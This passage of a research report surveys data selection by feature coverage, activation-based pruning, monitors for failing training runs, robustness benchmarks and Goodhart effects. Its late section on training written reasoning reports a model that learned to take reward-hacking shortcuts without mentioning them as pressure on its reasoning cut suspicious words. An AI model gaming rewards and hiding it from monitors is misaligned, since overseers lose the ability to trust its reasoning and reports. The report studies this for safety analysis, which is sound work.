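| Examples for missing, relevant features | 62.6% |

Targeting random features gave about half of the total gain over the baseline, so part of the benefit came from having a long list of specific things to write about, whether or not they filled a gap. Choosing missing, relevant features added another 12 points, which is the best evidence for the measure. The lead over SynAlign is less certain, because it is smaller than the standard deviation of either method's results.

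The method did much less for mathematics and programming. Across three models, accuracy on maths word problems rose by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points, and the share of programming problems solved at the first attempt rose by 0 to 1.5. Li, Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends on several layers working together, which features from a single layer can't capture. Another possible reason is that a toxicity detector mainly needs more kinds of toxic message, whereas a model that is bad at maths needs correct solutions. If the model writing the examples can't solve probability problems, knowing that the data lacks them doesn't help much.

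### Selecting from a large existing collection

Many teams already have more labelled examples than they want to train on, so they don't need to generate any. In *Hierarchical Data Selection via Manifold Coverage and Sparse Feature Coverage*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) present MASS, a method for choosing a small part of such a collection. They tested it on models that answer questions about images.

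MASS first sorts the examples into 256 groups with similar questions. It then uses a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features to choose examples within each group, one at a time. Each candidate's score is the sum of two parts:

coverage gain = average over its active features of (relative strength ÷ (1 + number of chosen examples that already have the feature))

quality = another model's rating of the example, from 0 to 1

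Suppose a candidate activates two features at full strength, one that no chosen example has and one that three already have. The coverage gain is (1 + 1/4)/2 = 0.625. This formula still gives some credit for a second or third example of a feature, whereas feature activation coverage counts a feature as soon as one text activates it.

With 10% of one dataset, MASS reached 102.1% of the performance of a model trained on all the data, compared with 95.3% for a random 10%. Grouping alone gave 97.7%, and choosing by sparse features without the groups gave 101.4%, so the features accounted for most of the gain over random selection. Removing the quality ratings lowered the full method's result to 100.0%, still well above random selection. Sun, Yang and colleagues don't report a version that used only the quality ratings, so the contribution of coverage remains somewhat unclear.

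MASS's advantage was less consistent in other tests. With 5% of the data, MASS scored 99.5% and a method that removes near-duplicates scored 99.45%. The result with 10% of the data varied from 98.9% to 102.7% depending on the size of the network that forms the groups, a wider range than the gap between MASS and its closest rival. When Sun, Yang and colleagues used the selected data to train two other models, MASS's lead over random selection ranged from 0.6 to 4.4 points, and training on all the data was always better.

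Their study also comes closest to comparing coverage with uncertainty. One of the methods it compares with MASS, EL2N, selects examples on which a partly trained model's answers are furthest from the correct ones. EL2N did worse than random selection with 5% and 10% of one dataset, but almost matched MASS with 15% of the other (102.5% against 102.8%). It needs labels, so it isn't strictly an uncertainty score. None of these studies compares uncertainty scores with feature coverage on the same unlabelled data and with the same budget.

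### Why features might work where neurons failed

Feature activation coverage, unlike neuron coverage, counts only what is relevant to the task, and each gap comes with a description that a person or a language model can act on. Either difference could explain its better results.

One experiment suggests that the descriptions matter. Li, Wu and colleagues replaced a fifth of them with descriptions of other features while keeping the list of gaps the same. The toxicity score fell from 62.6% to 58.9%, though some of this drop could be chance because results varied between runs. When they instead reversed a fifth of the relevance judgements, the score fell to 59.7%.

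MASS has no relevance filter and still usually beats random selection, which complicates the explanation. But its collections consisted of training examples for answering questions about images, so most of their features may already have been relevant. A filter probably matters more when the features come from a general-purpose model.

The comparison with random features doesn't settle the matter either, since a random feature may be irrelevant, already covered, or both. A team could separate these possibilities by generating the same number of examples with the same language model and changing only the target:

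| Target of the new examples | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Relevant features that the data already covers | Does filling gaps matter, or only staying on topic? |
| Missing features that are irrelevant to the task | Does relevance matter, or does any new variety help? |
| Gaps that a language model finds by reading both datasets | Does the team need an autoencoder? |
| Inactive neurons, described by the passages that activate them most | Are features better than neurons, or do the descriptions explain the gain? |

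The comparison with a language model's list of gaps matters most in practice. If a model can detect from samples of the two datasets that one has no messages about cheating, and write some that work as well as data chosen by feature coverage, the team can skip the autoencoder. If feature coverage still works better, the model's activations must reveal useful gaps that are hard to see in the text.

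## Do activation statistics save computation?

Better training data saves computation indirectly, because a team can train on fewer examples. The team can also use activation statistics to save computation more directly, by identifying parts of a finished network to remove, so that each prediction takes less work, and by detecting a failing training run before it wastes days of processor time.

### Neurons that are usually off

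Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Network Trimming*, introduced the average percentage of zeros (APoZ) for networks that use ReLU:

APoZ of a neuron = outputs that are exactly zero ÷ all its outputs on a validation set

A channel has one output for each position in an image, so its count includes every position in every image. The layer that illustrated the coverage criteria earlier, with neurons A, B and C, gives these values:

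| Neuron | First input | Second | Third | Fourth | APoZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 0/4 = 0% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 3/4 = 75% |
| C | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0/4 = 0% |

Hu and colleagues use the measure in a loop:

1. Train the network normally.
2. Calculate the APoZ of every neuron in one or two layers.
3. Remove the neurons whose APoZ is more than one standard deviation above the layer's average.
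4. Retrain the smaller network, starting from the weights that remain.
5. Measure accuracy and repeat, stopping when the network is small enough or accuracy falls too far.

Here the average is 25% and the standard deviation is about 35 points, so the cut-off is about 60% and the team would remove B. But in the earlier example, B outputs zero for three inputs and, for the fourth, is the only neuron that switches off neuron D in the next layer. APoZ doesn't capture how much that contribution matters, because it measures only how often a neuron contributes. Retraining can make up for the loss of B only if the training data has enough inputs like the fourth.

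### Smaller networks with higher accuracy

Hu and colleagues tested the loop on VGG-16, a large image classifier of the time, in which 631 neurons had an APoZ above 90%. They trimmed the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected layer, which together held about 100 million of the network's 138 million weights.

| Neurons left in the two layers | Compression | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
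|---|---|---|---|
| 512 and 4,096 (original) | 1.00 | 68.36% | not retrained |
| 488 and 3,477 | 1.19 | 64.09% | 71.17% |
| 430 and 2,479 | 1.71 | 68.67% | 71.06% |
| 400 and 1,787 | 2.28 | 68.58% | 70.64% |
| 390 and 1,513 | 2.59 | 69.29% | 70.44% |

The final network had 61% fewer weights and was two points more accurate than the original. Hu and colleagues suggest that a smaller layer overfits less, but the results better fit the explanation that the extra training helped and the pruning did slight harm. The whole gain came in the first round, when the network had lost only about 16% of its weights, and accuracy then drifted down as pruning continued. Retraining the original network for as long would have separated the two effects.

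The experiments also lack a comparison with a network pruned at random by the same amount, so they show that VGG-16 had more weights than it needed but not that APoZ is a good way to find the unneeded ones. One result suggests it may not be. When smaller versions of a digit classifier were trained from scratch, the average APoZ of the trimmed layer rose from 52% to 55% even though the layer had shrunk from 500 neurons to 303. If APoZ measured spare capacity, it should have fallen. It evidently depends on how training went as well as on how many neurons the task needs.

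Teams can also save a lot of computation without looking at activations. In *Ps and Qs*, Hawks, Duarte and colleagues (2021) worked on a classifier for particle collisions at CERN, which has to produce a result in about a millionth of a second. They removed the 80% of weights closest to zero and stored the rest in 6 bits instead of 32. Accuracy dropped from 76.98% to 76.60%, and their estimate of the arithmetic required fell by a factor of about 25. Most of that reduction came from the lower precision, since using 6 bits without removing any weights already cut the estimate by a factor of 11.

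Hawks and colleagues measured activations to compare networks, not to choose weights. Their measure, neural efficiency, is the entropy of a layer's on-off patterns divided by its number of neurons. In the layer above, three inputs give on-off-on and one gives on-on-on, so the entropy is 0.81 bits out of a possible 3, or 27%. Networks with similar accuracy could have quite different efficiencies. The measure is hard to act on because a high value can mean either that a layer uses its neurons well or that it has too few.

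### Pruning language models

APoZ doesn't work well for most current language models because their activation functions are smoother than ReLU and rarely output exactly zero. Newer methods use the size of the activations instead.

*SPQ* (2026) averages each neuron's activation size over a set of sample texts, called calibration data, and can use the layer averages to decide how much of each layer to prune. Suppose three layers have average activations of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, and the team allows pruning of 10% to 30% of each layer. The least active layer then loses 30% of its neurons, the middle one 20% and the most active 10%.

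Another method, Wanda, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of the activation it receives, according to *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026). A weight of 0.5 on an input of typical size 1 scores 0.5, and a weight of 0.1 on an input of typical size 10 scores 1. Pruning by weight size would remove the smaller weight first, while Wanda would keep it. This seems right in principle, since the next neuron receives the product.

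There are two reasons for caution. Activations depend on the texts that produce them, and *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) cites evidence that the choice of calibration data substantially affects the pruned model, especially when a team removes many weights. For example, a neuron that handles Hindi will look useless if the calibration texts are all in English. *Train Large, Deploy Compact* (2025) makes the more theoretical objection that activation-based methods for removing whole neurons are designed to keep each part's output nearly the same, but a small change in one part can have a large effect on the final answer. It argues for scoring weights by their effect on the overall loss, which takes more computation.

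A network can also keep all its weights and skip calculations only when they don't matter for the current input. In the small layer above, this would mean ignoring B for the first three inputs and using it for the fourth, which avoids the error that APoZ causes. *Motivating Next-Gen Accelerators with Flexible (N:M) Activation Sparsity* (2025) tested this on four language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Setting activations to zero preserved the models' abilities better than setting the same share of weights to zero. But the experiments simulated the method in software and measured no gain in speed, and the model still has to store every weight. Performance also fell much more on an instruction-following test, where the model has to write text, than on multiple-choice questions.

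Activation-based scores have a plausible advantage over weight size, but they may not save more computation on a particular model. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) reports that industry still mostly prunes by weight size, partly because more elaborate methods are harder to implement. It also describes random pruning as a convenient control. A team could prune three copies of its model by the same amount, one by activations, one by weight size and one at random, and then retrain them equally. If the random copy performs nearly as well as the one pruned by activations, the activation statistics have contributed little.

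### Uneven losses between classes

The pruned retinal network kept its overall accuracy while finding fewer diseased eyes. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) give much stronger evidence of this pattern. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each class, they tested whether accuracy relative to the network's overall accuracy differed between the pruned and unpruned networks.

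| Compression | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significant shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 |
| All weights kept, in 8-bit whole numbers | 76.46% | 119 |

With 1,000 classes and a 5% significance level, about 50 classes would show a shift by chance, so the result for 30% pruning is weak. At 70% pruning the effect is clear, even though overall accuracy fell by less than two points. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the declines in other classes were much larger.

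Part of the damage may be less serious than it looks. Hooker and colleagues picked out the images on which pruned and unpruned networks usually disagreed, and asked 85 people to describe a sample of them. About 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images, and 59% showed several objects, compared with 40%. If a picture shows both a canoe and a paddle, a changed answer isn't necessarily a worse one. However, 44% of these images required distinguishing between similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others, and losing that ability would matter a great deal in medicine.

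Pruning removed the smallest weights from these networks rather than the least active neurons. Pruning by APoZ could well reduce accuracy on rare cases more. If a disease appears in 1% of images and a neuron responds only to that disease, the neuron's APoZ is at least 99%, so it would be among the first removed.

Checking accuracy class by class is the obvious safeguard, but it needs enough examples of each class. With 50 test images of a rare class, a fall from 80% to 70% means five more errors, which could easily be chance. Lowering the precision of the weights may be a safer first step. Storing them in 8 bits instead of 32 shrinks a network about as much as removing 75% of them, and in Hooker and colleagues' experiments it affected far fewer classes than removing 70%.

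### Warning signs during training

Activation statistics can also save computation while a network is still training. Some signals establish that something has gone wrong, while others only suggest it:

| Signal | What it establishes | What it leaves open | Common responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron outputs zero for every training input | The neuron contributes nothing on this data | Why it went silent, and whether other data would activate it | Reset its weights, lower the learning rate, or change the activation function |
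| An activation becomes infinite or undefined | The numbers have exceeded what the format can hold | Which earlier step made them grow | Use a format with a wider range, or rescale the activations |
| Attention scores keep growing | Nothing certain | Whether training will fail, and why | Limit or rescale the vectors that produce the scores |

Engineers call a neuron dead when it outputs zero for every training input. Such a neuron rarely recovers by itself. Training adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in it would affect the loss. If the neuron's sum is well below zero for every input, a tiny change has no effect, so training doesn't correct its weights. The second neuron in the report's first example, with weights of 0 and −2, is stuck this way. A dormant neuron still produces some output, but much less than the rest of its layer. The team has to choose the threshold for "dormant",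 so dormancy is only a hint that a neuron is not useful.

Exploding activations come from repeated multiplication. If each layer makes a typical activation 1.5 times larger, a value of 1 grows to about 85,000 after 28 layers, which exceeds the standard 16-bit format's limit of 65,504. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* lost two of its 24 planned runs because activations deep in a Gemma 3 model overflowed. The developers of BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, had repeated failures with the same format. They switched to bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a much wider range but fewer digits, and limited the size of each training step's gradients.

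### Attention-score clipping in Kimi K2

In a language model, attention sets how much each token draws on the others. Each token has a query vector and a key vector, and an attention score is the dot product of one token's query and another's key, divided by a constant. The softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%. Scores of 2 and 1 become 73% and 27%, while scores of 20 and 10 become 99.995% and 0.005%. If scores keep growing, each token draws on just one other. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes the results as overly peaked attention and sudden jumps in the gradients.

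The Chinese company Moonshot had this problem when it prepared to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. Bai, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi K2*, report that in a trial model with 53 billion parameters the largest score soon passed 1,000, a level that usually makes training unstable. Their remedy, QK-Clip, works on each attention head (one of many parallel attention calculations in a layer) after every training step:

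1. Take the head's largest score in the current batch, which the model has already calculated.
2. If it is 100 or less, do nothing.
3. Otherwise, multiply the head's query weights and key weights by √(100 ÷ largest score).

For a largest score of 400, the factor is √0.25, or 0.5. Halving both the queries and the keys divides every score by four, so the largest becomes 100. Kimi K2's heads share part of their keys. For that part, the method shrinks only the queries, so correcting one head doesn't affect the others.

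During the first 70,000 steps, 12.7% of the model's 3,904 heads (about 500) exceeded the limit at least once. After that none did, so clipping had no further effect. The team trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens without any spikes in the loss.

*Kimi K2* includes no full-size run without clipping, which would have been extremely expensive. Its controlled comparison used two 3-billion-parameter models, one of them clipped at a stricter limit of 30. Their losses were almost the same, which shows that clipping did no harm at that size, but not that the large model would have failed without it.

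The limit of 100 doesn't separate healthy models from faulty ones in general either. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured scores of about 4,800 and found 26 to 28 heads above 100 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished model that works well. Moonshot's rule would have altered heads whose scores are large by design.

### One alarm, several responses

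*One QK Channel, Many Sources* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides the comparison that is missing at full scale, using small language models. The team, which is different from DeepHunter's, trained the models with a deliberate fault in which the software kept running totals in the attention calculation with too few digits. Training looked normal for hundreds of steps and then collapsed.

Their monitor ran four fixed texts through the model every 50 to 200 steps. For each layer it averaged the largest score of each query, and it raised an alarm when any layer's average exceeded 30. Because this is an average and Moonshot's figure is a maximum, the two limits aren't comparable. Xie and colleagues then varied the response to the alarm:

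| Response | Final training loss |
|---|---|
| None | 10.61 and 9.86 |
| Rescale all queries and keys to a standard size from then on | Healthy in all six runs |
| Clip queries and keys | 3.67 and 3.70 |
| Change how softmax handles its largest value | 6.45 and 8.07 |
| Cut the learning rate to a tenth | 6.65 |

Healthy runs end at around 3.6. Returning to an earlier checkpoint, reshuffling the data and resetting the optimiser also failed, because the fault was still there. An engineer who saw the loss rising might well have tried this or a lower learning rate first, and either would have wasted more computation.

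The alarm doesn't identify the cause. When Xie and colleagues introduced a different fault, coarse rounding of the gradients in parts of the network outside attention, the same scores grew and the same rescaling kept training stable. The alarm also went off in a run that had no fault and would not have collapsed. That false alarm did little harm, because the rescaled run finished with almost the same loss as one that used rescaling throughout. Limits from 10 to 100 all prevented the collapse, so the exact setting hardly mattered.

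This is the best evidence that acting on an activation statistic can save a training run. But runs that rescaled queries and keys from the first step did just as well, which suggests that a team that can do this doesn't need to monitor the statistic. Monitoring is more useful when rescaling doesn't fit the model's design, which was Moonshot's reason for clipping.

### Faults that the loss doesn't reveal

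Many training errors never cause a collapse. While BLOOM was training on 384 processors, a software bug limited the gradients on only one processor in each group. Weights that should have been identical slowly drifted apart, but the loss looked normal, and the team didn't notice for ten days.

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents TrainCheck, a tool for catching such errors. It records what happens in training programs that work correctly, infers rules from them, such as that processors must hold identical copies of certain weights, and checks new runs against these rules. The researchers recreated 20 real errors. TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training step of the error taking effect, and its reports identified the exact cause in ten cases. Methods that look for odd behaviour in the loss, accuracy or gradients detected two, and tools that check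 the dimensions of the data detected one. The researchers also ran the corrected version of each program and didn't count alarms that occurred there too, so the comparison is fair. TrainCheck also found six previously unknown bugs.

It usually slowed training by less than 2%. False alarms were rare when the rules came from five or six similar programs, but there can be many when the example program is a poor match. In one case, 48 of the 100 warnings produced by rules from a single unrelated program were irrelevant.

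However, TrainCheck's success isn't evidence for activation statistics. To save space, TrainCheck stores a short code for each array of numbers instead of the numbers themselves. It can tell whether two arrays are identical but not whether activations are growing, so it would miss the problem Moonshot faced. Its rules diagnose faults because they must hold in a correct program, whereas nobody knows exactly how large an attention score should be.

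Some tests that need less computation have the same advantage. *torchtest2* (2026) describes an earlier tool, TheDeepChecker, that first checks, before training, whether the loss has its expected starting value. An untrained network with ten equally likely classes should give each a probability of about 10%, for a loss of about −ln(0.1), or 2.3. A very different value suggests a mistake in the program or the initial weights. The tool then checks whether the network can learn a single small batch of examples, which takes far less time than a full training run.

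Activations can also help diagnose a problem if there is something to compare them with. *TTrace* (2025) compares the numbers inside a network trained across many processors with those from a trusted reference version of the program. Rounding makes small differences unavoidable, so it calculates how large a difference rounding alone could produce. A larger difference points to a bug, and where it appears helps the team find the cause.

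## Do robustness scores stay informative when teams optimise them?

Teams usually try to make a network more robust by measuring its errors on noisy or attacked inputs, adding such inputs to the training data, retraining and measuring again. Dong and colleagues produced their 75 retrained networks this way, and ISSD used the same process on its tunnel detector, with small gains. A better score after retraining is hard to interpret, because the network may have learned to handle the disturbances in the test and little else.

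### Noise, attacks and proofs

Researchers measure robustness in three main ways:

- Accuracy on natural corruptions, such as blur, snow or heavy image compression. The standard test set, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of corruption to photographs at five strengths.
- Accuracy under attack. Software searches for the most harmful change to each image within a limit. A limit of 8/255, for example, lets it shift every colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.
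- Certified accuracy, the share of images for which a proof shows that the network is right and that no change within the limit can alter its answer.

Attacks give an upper bound on a network's robustness, and proofs give a lower bound. If a network gets 60 of 100 images right under attack and a proof guarantees 20, its true score is between 20 and 60. A better attack may lower the upper bound, and a better proof may raise the lower one.

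One simple proof uses the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a layer can magnify a change. To find it, we add up the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights and take the largest total in the layer. In the three-neuron layer from the first section, the totals are 5, 2 and 2, so the constant is 5. If neither input changes by more than 0.01, no activation can change by more than 0.05. Multiplying the largest input change by every layer's constant gives a limit on how much each final output can change. If the winning class leads by more than twice that limit, the network's answer can't change.

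The guarantee is valid but quickly becomes too loose to be useful as layers are added. With ten layers that each have a constant of 5, the product is almost 10 million, so a change of 0.01 in the input is only guaranteed to move an output by less than 100,000. Real changes are much smaller, because the worst case for one layer rarely coincides with the worst case for the next. Tighter methods exist, but Dong and colleagues wrote in 2019 that these did not scale to the most advanced networks.

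A network can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Each of these made-up networks comes first once:

| Network | Right on noisy images | Right under attack | Proven right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 35% | 2% |
| B | 75% | 60% | 15% |
| C | 65% | 50% | 40% |

A team worried about dirty lenses should choose A, and one worried about attackers should probably choose B. C makes sense only for a team that needs a guarantee badly enough to accept many more ordinary mistakes.

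### Different rankings on the same corruptions

Even a team that cares only about natural corruptions has to decide how to summarise them. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested 11 models that answer questions about images. They used 49 kinds of alteration, most of them at three strengths, which made 133 settings. Their main summary takes into account that a model can answer some questions without looking at the picture:

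relative corruption error = drop in accuracy ÷ (accuracy with the intact image − accuracy with no image)

If a model scores 88% with the image and 40% without it, a drop of 12 points is a relative error of 25%. The table converts the average relative errors back into points, for three of the nine models in the main comparison:

| Model | Accuracy on intact images | Average drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
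| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 1.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 2.1 points | 33.9 points |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6% | 2.7 points | 29.4 points |

Molmo2-8B lost less than InternVL3.5-14B on average but had the largest single drop of all nine models. The models' ranking also depends on the task. Qwen3-VL-30B had the lowest relative error on these questions, which depend heavily on the image, but the third-highest on a benchmark that requires more specialist reasoning.

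People are also poor judges of which corruptions reduce accuracy most. Severe darkening lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points on average, while mild "glass blur", which looks much less serious, lowered it by 8.1. Resampling, which software routinely does when resizing a picture, caused some of the largest drops. A developer who chose training noise by eye could easily miss the network's most important weakness.

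Turning images upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 corruptions at full strength. Part of that harm may come from the test itself, since the correct answer to "Which object is on top?" changes when the picture is upside down.

### Transfer between disturbances

Early results on transfer were discouraging. Geirhos and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks*, found that networks trained on one distortion could beat people on it but did very badly on others. Training on salt-and-pepper noise didn't even help with another kind of random pixel noise.

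Training a network on one kind of disturbance can make it better or worse at handling others, so a team can't assume that gains will transfer. Yin and colleagues (2019) found that training on Gaussian noise or adversarial images helped with disturbances that affect fine detail, including other kinds of noise, but hurt performance on fog and changes in contrast, which affect broad areas of the image. Rusak and colleagues (2020), however, found that carefully tuned training on simple noise helped with many disturbances that were not in the training data.

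Mintun and colleagues (2021) offer the plausible explanation that training on altered images helps most when those images resemble the test corruptions. Several popular training methods did noticeably worse on new corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. Some of the apparent progress on ImageNet-C therefore came from training on similar alterations, even though nobody had trained on the test corruptions themselves.

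Researchers have since widened the tests. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) uses ImageNet-C, Mintun's set of ten new corruptions, and another twelve that imitate distortions in three-dimensional scenes. It also applies ImageNet-C's original 15 corruptions to a newer collection of photographs.

Another option is to keep some corruptions out of training. *BIRD* (2025) starts from networks trained to withstand 15 types of corruption, transfers their robustness to other networks, and tests those on four types held back from training. This is much fairer than testing on the same types, but perhaps not as strict as it sounds, because the held-back types include speckle noise and Gaussian blur, and the training types include three other kinds of noise and four other kinds of blur. Holding back every kind of blur would be a harder test.

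Robustness under one limit on an attacker's changes may not transfer to another limit either, because each can allow attacks that the other forbids. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 3,072 colour values. One common limit lets an attacker change each value by up to 8/255, when values run from 0 to 1. Another restricts the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, to 0.5 on the same scale. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a total change of about 1.74, more than three times what the second limit allows. But the second limit lets an attacker change a single value by half its range, which the first forbids.

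### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training, which means training on attacked images, usually makes a network less accurate on ordinary ones. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured this cost for 186 networks on RobustBench, the main public ranking of networks by accuracy under attack. The table shows the most robust network in each category, and the average cost for networks whose design also has a published score after ordinary training:

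| Images and limit | Best network, ordinary images | Best network, under attack | Average cost in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 75.1% | 44.8% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

These drops in accuracy are approximate because the ordinary and robust versions of a design came from different teams, which sometimes used different training methods or extra data. For ImageNet, Bunzel deliberately took many of the ordinary versions' scores from older training recipes, so the drop from a well-trained modern network is probably larger.

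Robust training lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. The robust ImageNet networks averaged 73.1% on ordinary images and 46.7% under attack, while ordinary training of the same designs would have given about 81.6% on ordinary images. If an ordinary network gets every attacked image wrong, which is close to what strong attacks achieve, the robust network gives more right answers only when attackers alter more than about 15% of the images. Robust training could still be justified at a much lower share if a successful attack does far more damage than an ordinary mistake, as it might in a security system.

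Ranking networks only by accuracy under attack hides the trade-off with ordinary accuracy. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists one CIFAR-10 network with 88.74% ordinary accuracy and 66.10% under attack, and a second with 93.69% and 63.89%. RobustBench ranks the first higher. But the second would give more correct answers unless attackers altered more than 69% of the images, so below that level it is the better choice if all mistakes are equally serious.

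The ranking is also ageing. Bunzel notes that its newest network dates from 2024 and that its image collections haven't changed for years. There may be little meaningful progress left to make on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that its best network got wrong under attack. After showing them to three people and GPT-4, the researchers judged that 727 were no longer valid pictures of their class. Leaving those out would raise the network's score from 73.7% to about 79.5%.

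People averaged about 90% on attacked images, close to the limit the study predicted for networks from how their scores grew with size and data. A future network that scored 97% would therefore be suspect. It would be giving the "right" label to images in which people can no longer see the object, so it might be relying on a quirk of the test.

### Defences that only defeated the test

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less informative once people make it a target. Some of the clearest examples come from research on adversarial attacks.

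Most attacks rely on the gradient, which shows how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the network's error. Suppose a developer adds a step that rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of ten. A tiny change now usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attack can't use it to choose which changes to make. The score under attack improves a lot. But images that fool the network still exist, and an attacker can find them by calculating the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there and then testing the results on the real network.

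Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that this problem was common. They examined recent defences that had passed their developers' own tests, found that most worked by disrupting the gradient in some way, and defeated nearly all of those with attacks designed for the purpose. This can happen without cheating, because developers who try many ideas and keep whichever scores best against a weak attack will tend to keep ideas that make that attack fail, whether or not they make the network more robust.

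Researchers responded with stronger standard tests. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and has no settings for the developer to choose. When they applied it to more than 50 published networks, nearly all had lower accuracy under attack than their papers reported. RobustBench now ranks networks using AutoAttack, so a developer can no longer rank highly by testing with a weak attack.

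However, teams can also optimise for a fixed test. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 published defences, even though their developers had tried to design attacks specifically against them. AutoAttack is best treated as a minimum standard, since a defence that fails it is certainly weak, but one that passes may resist only its four attacks.

### Years of reuse that did little harm

Researchers had been comparing networks on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images for years, so, as Goodhart's law might suggest, they could have been choosing designs that happened to suit those particular images. Recht and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by collecting new test images, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

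Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet images, but the networks' ranking hardly changed, and the better networks often had a larger lead than on the old images. If years of reusing the old images had favoured networks that scored well by luck, the newest networks should have lost most of their advantage. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

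This is good evidence that reusing a test set isn't always harmful, but it doesn't conflict with the history of failed defences. The ImageNet researchers used the test images to choose between finished networks, not to train them, and each choice gave them only a little information. They had no easy way to raise the score without improving recognition, whereas developers who tested against a weak attack did, and could find it by accident. Recht's new images also came from much the same source as the old ones, so we can't infer much from the result about how networks handle snow or attackers.

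### Training on written reasoning

A case from 2026 shows what can happen when a measure becomes part of training. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch "reward hacking", in which a model gets a good score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might write a program that returns the expected test results without calculating them.

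In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Dragan and Popa describe Google's approach to safety for its new model. Google analysed a small existing run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, to estimate the effects of such training. Its safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives the figures in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). During training, the frequency of words associated with hacking fell by 61%. But signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

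If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of them in the solutions, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell from about 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen a 61% drop, even though the number of shortcuts rose by 26%. Suspicious words fell much more than mentioned shortcuts did, so the model may also have learned to describe shortcuts more briefly or in milder language.

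Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, so training could not act on it directly. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is fairly good evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. But the first run was small and not part of any production model, so the effect could be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

### Perplexity as a limit on development

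OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about a measure that developers might use to decide when to stop. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>

If a model gives the right token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, its loss is (0.69 + 2.08)/2 = 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. On average, it does as well as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers usually measure perplexity after pretraining, when the model has learned to predict text, but before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems or behave as an assistant.

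In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's results for successive models and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, the first is that loss does not measure what models gain from reinforcement learning. The second is that developers could make the loss look worse without weakening the model. The third is that a limit on pretraining would lead developers to use more reinforcement learning,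 which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions.

The evidence that loss misses a lot is strong:

| Comparison | Loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies, because it depends on the text they test on and how they divide it into tokens.

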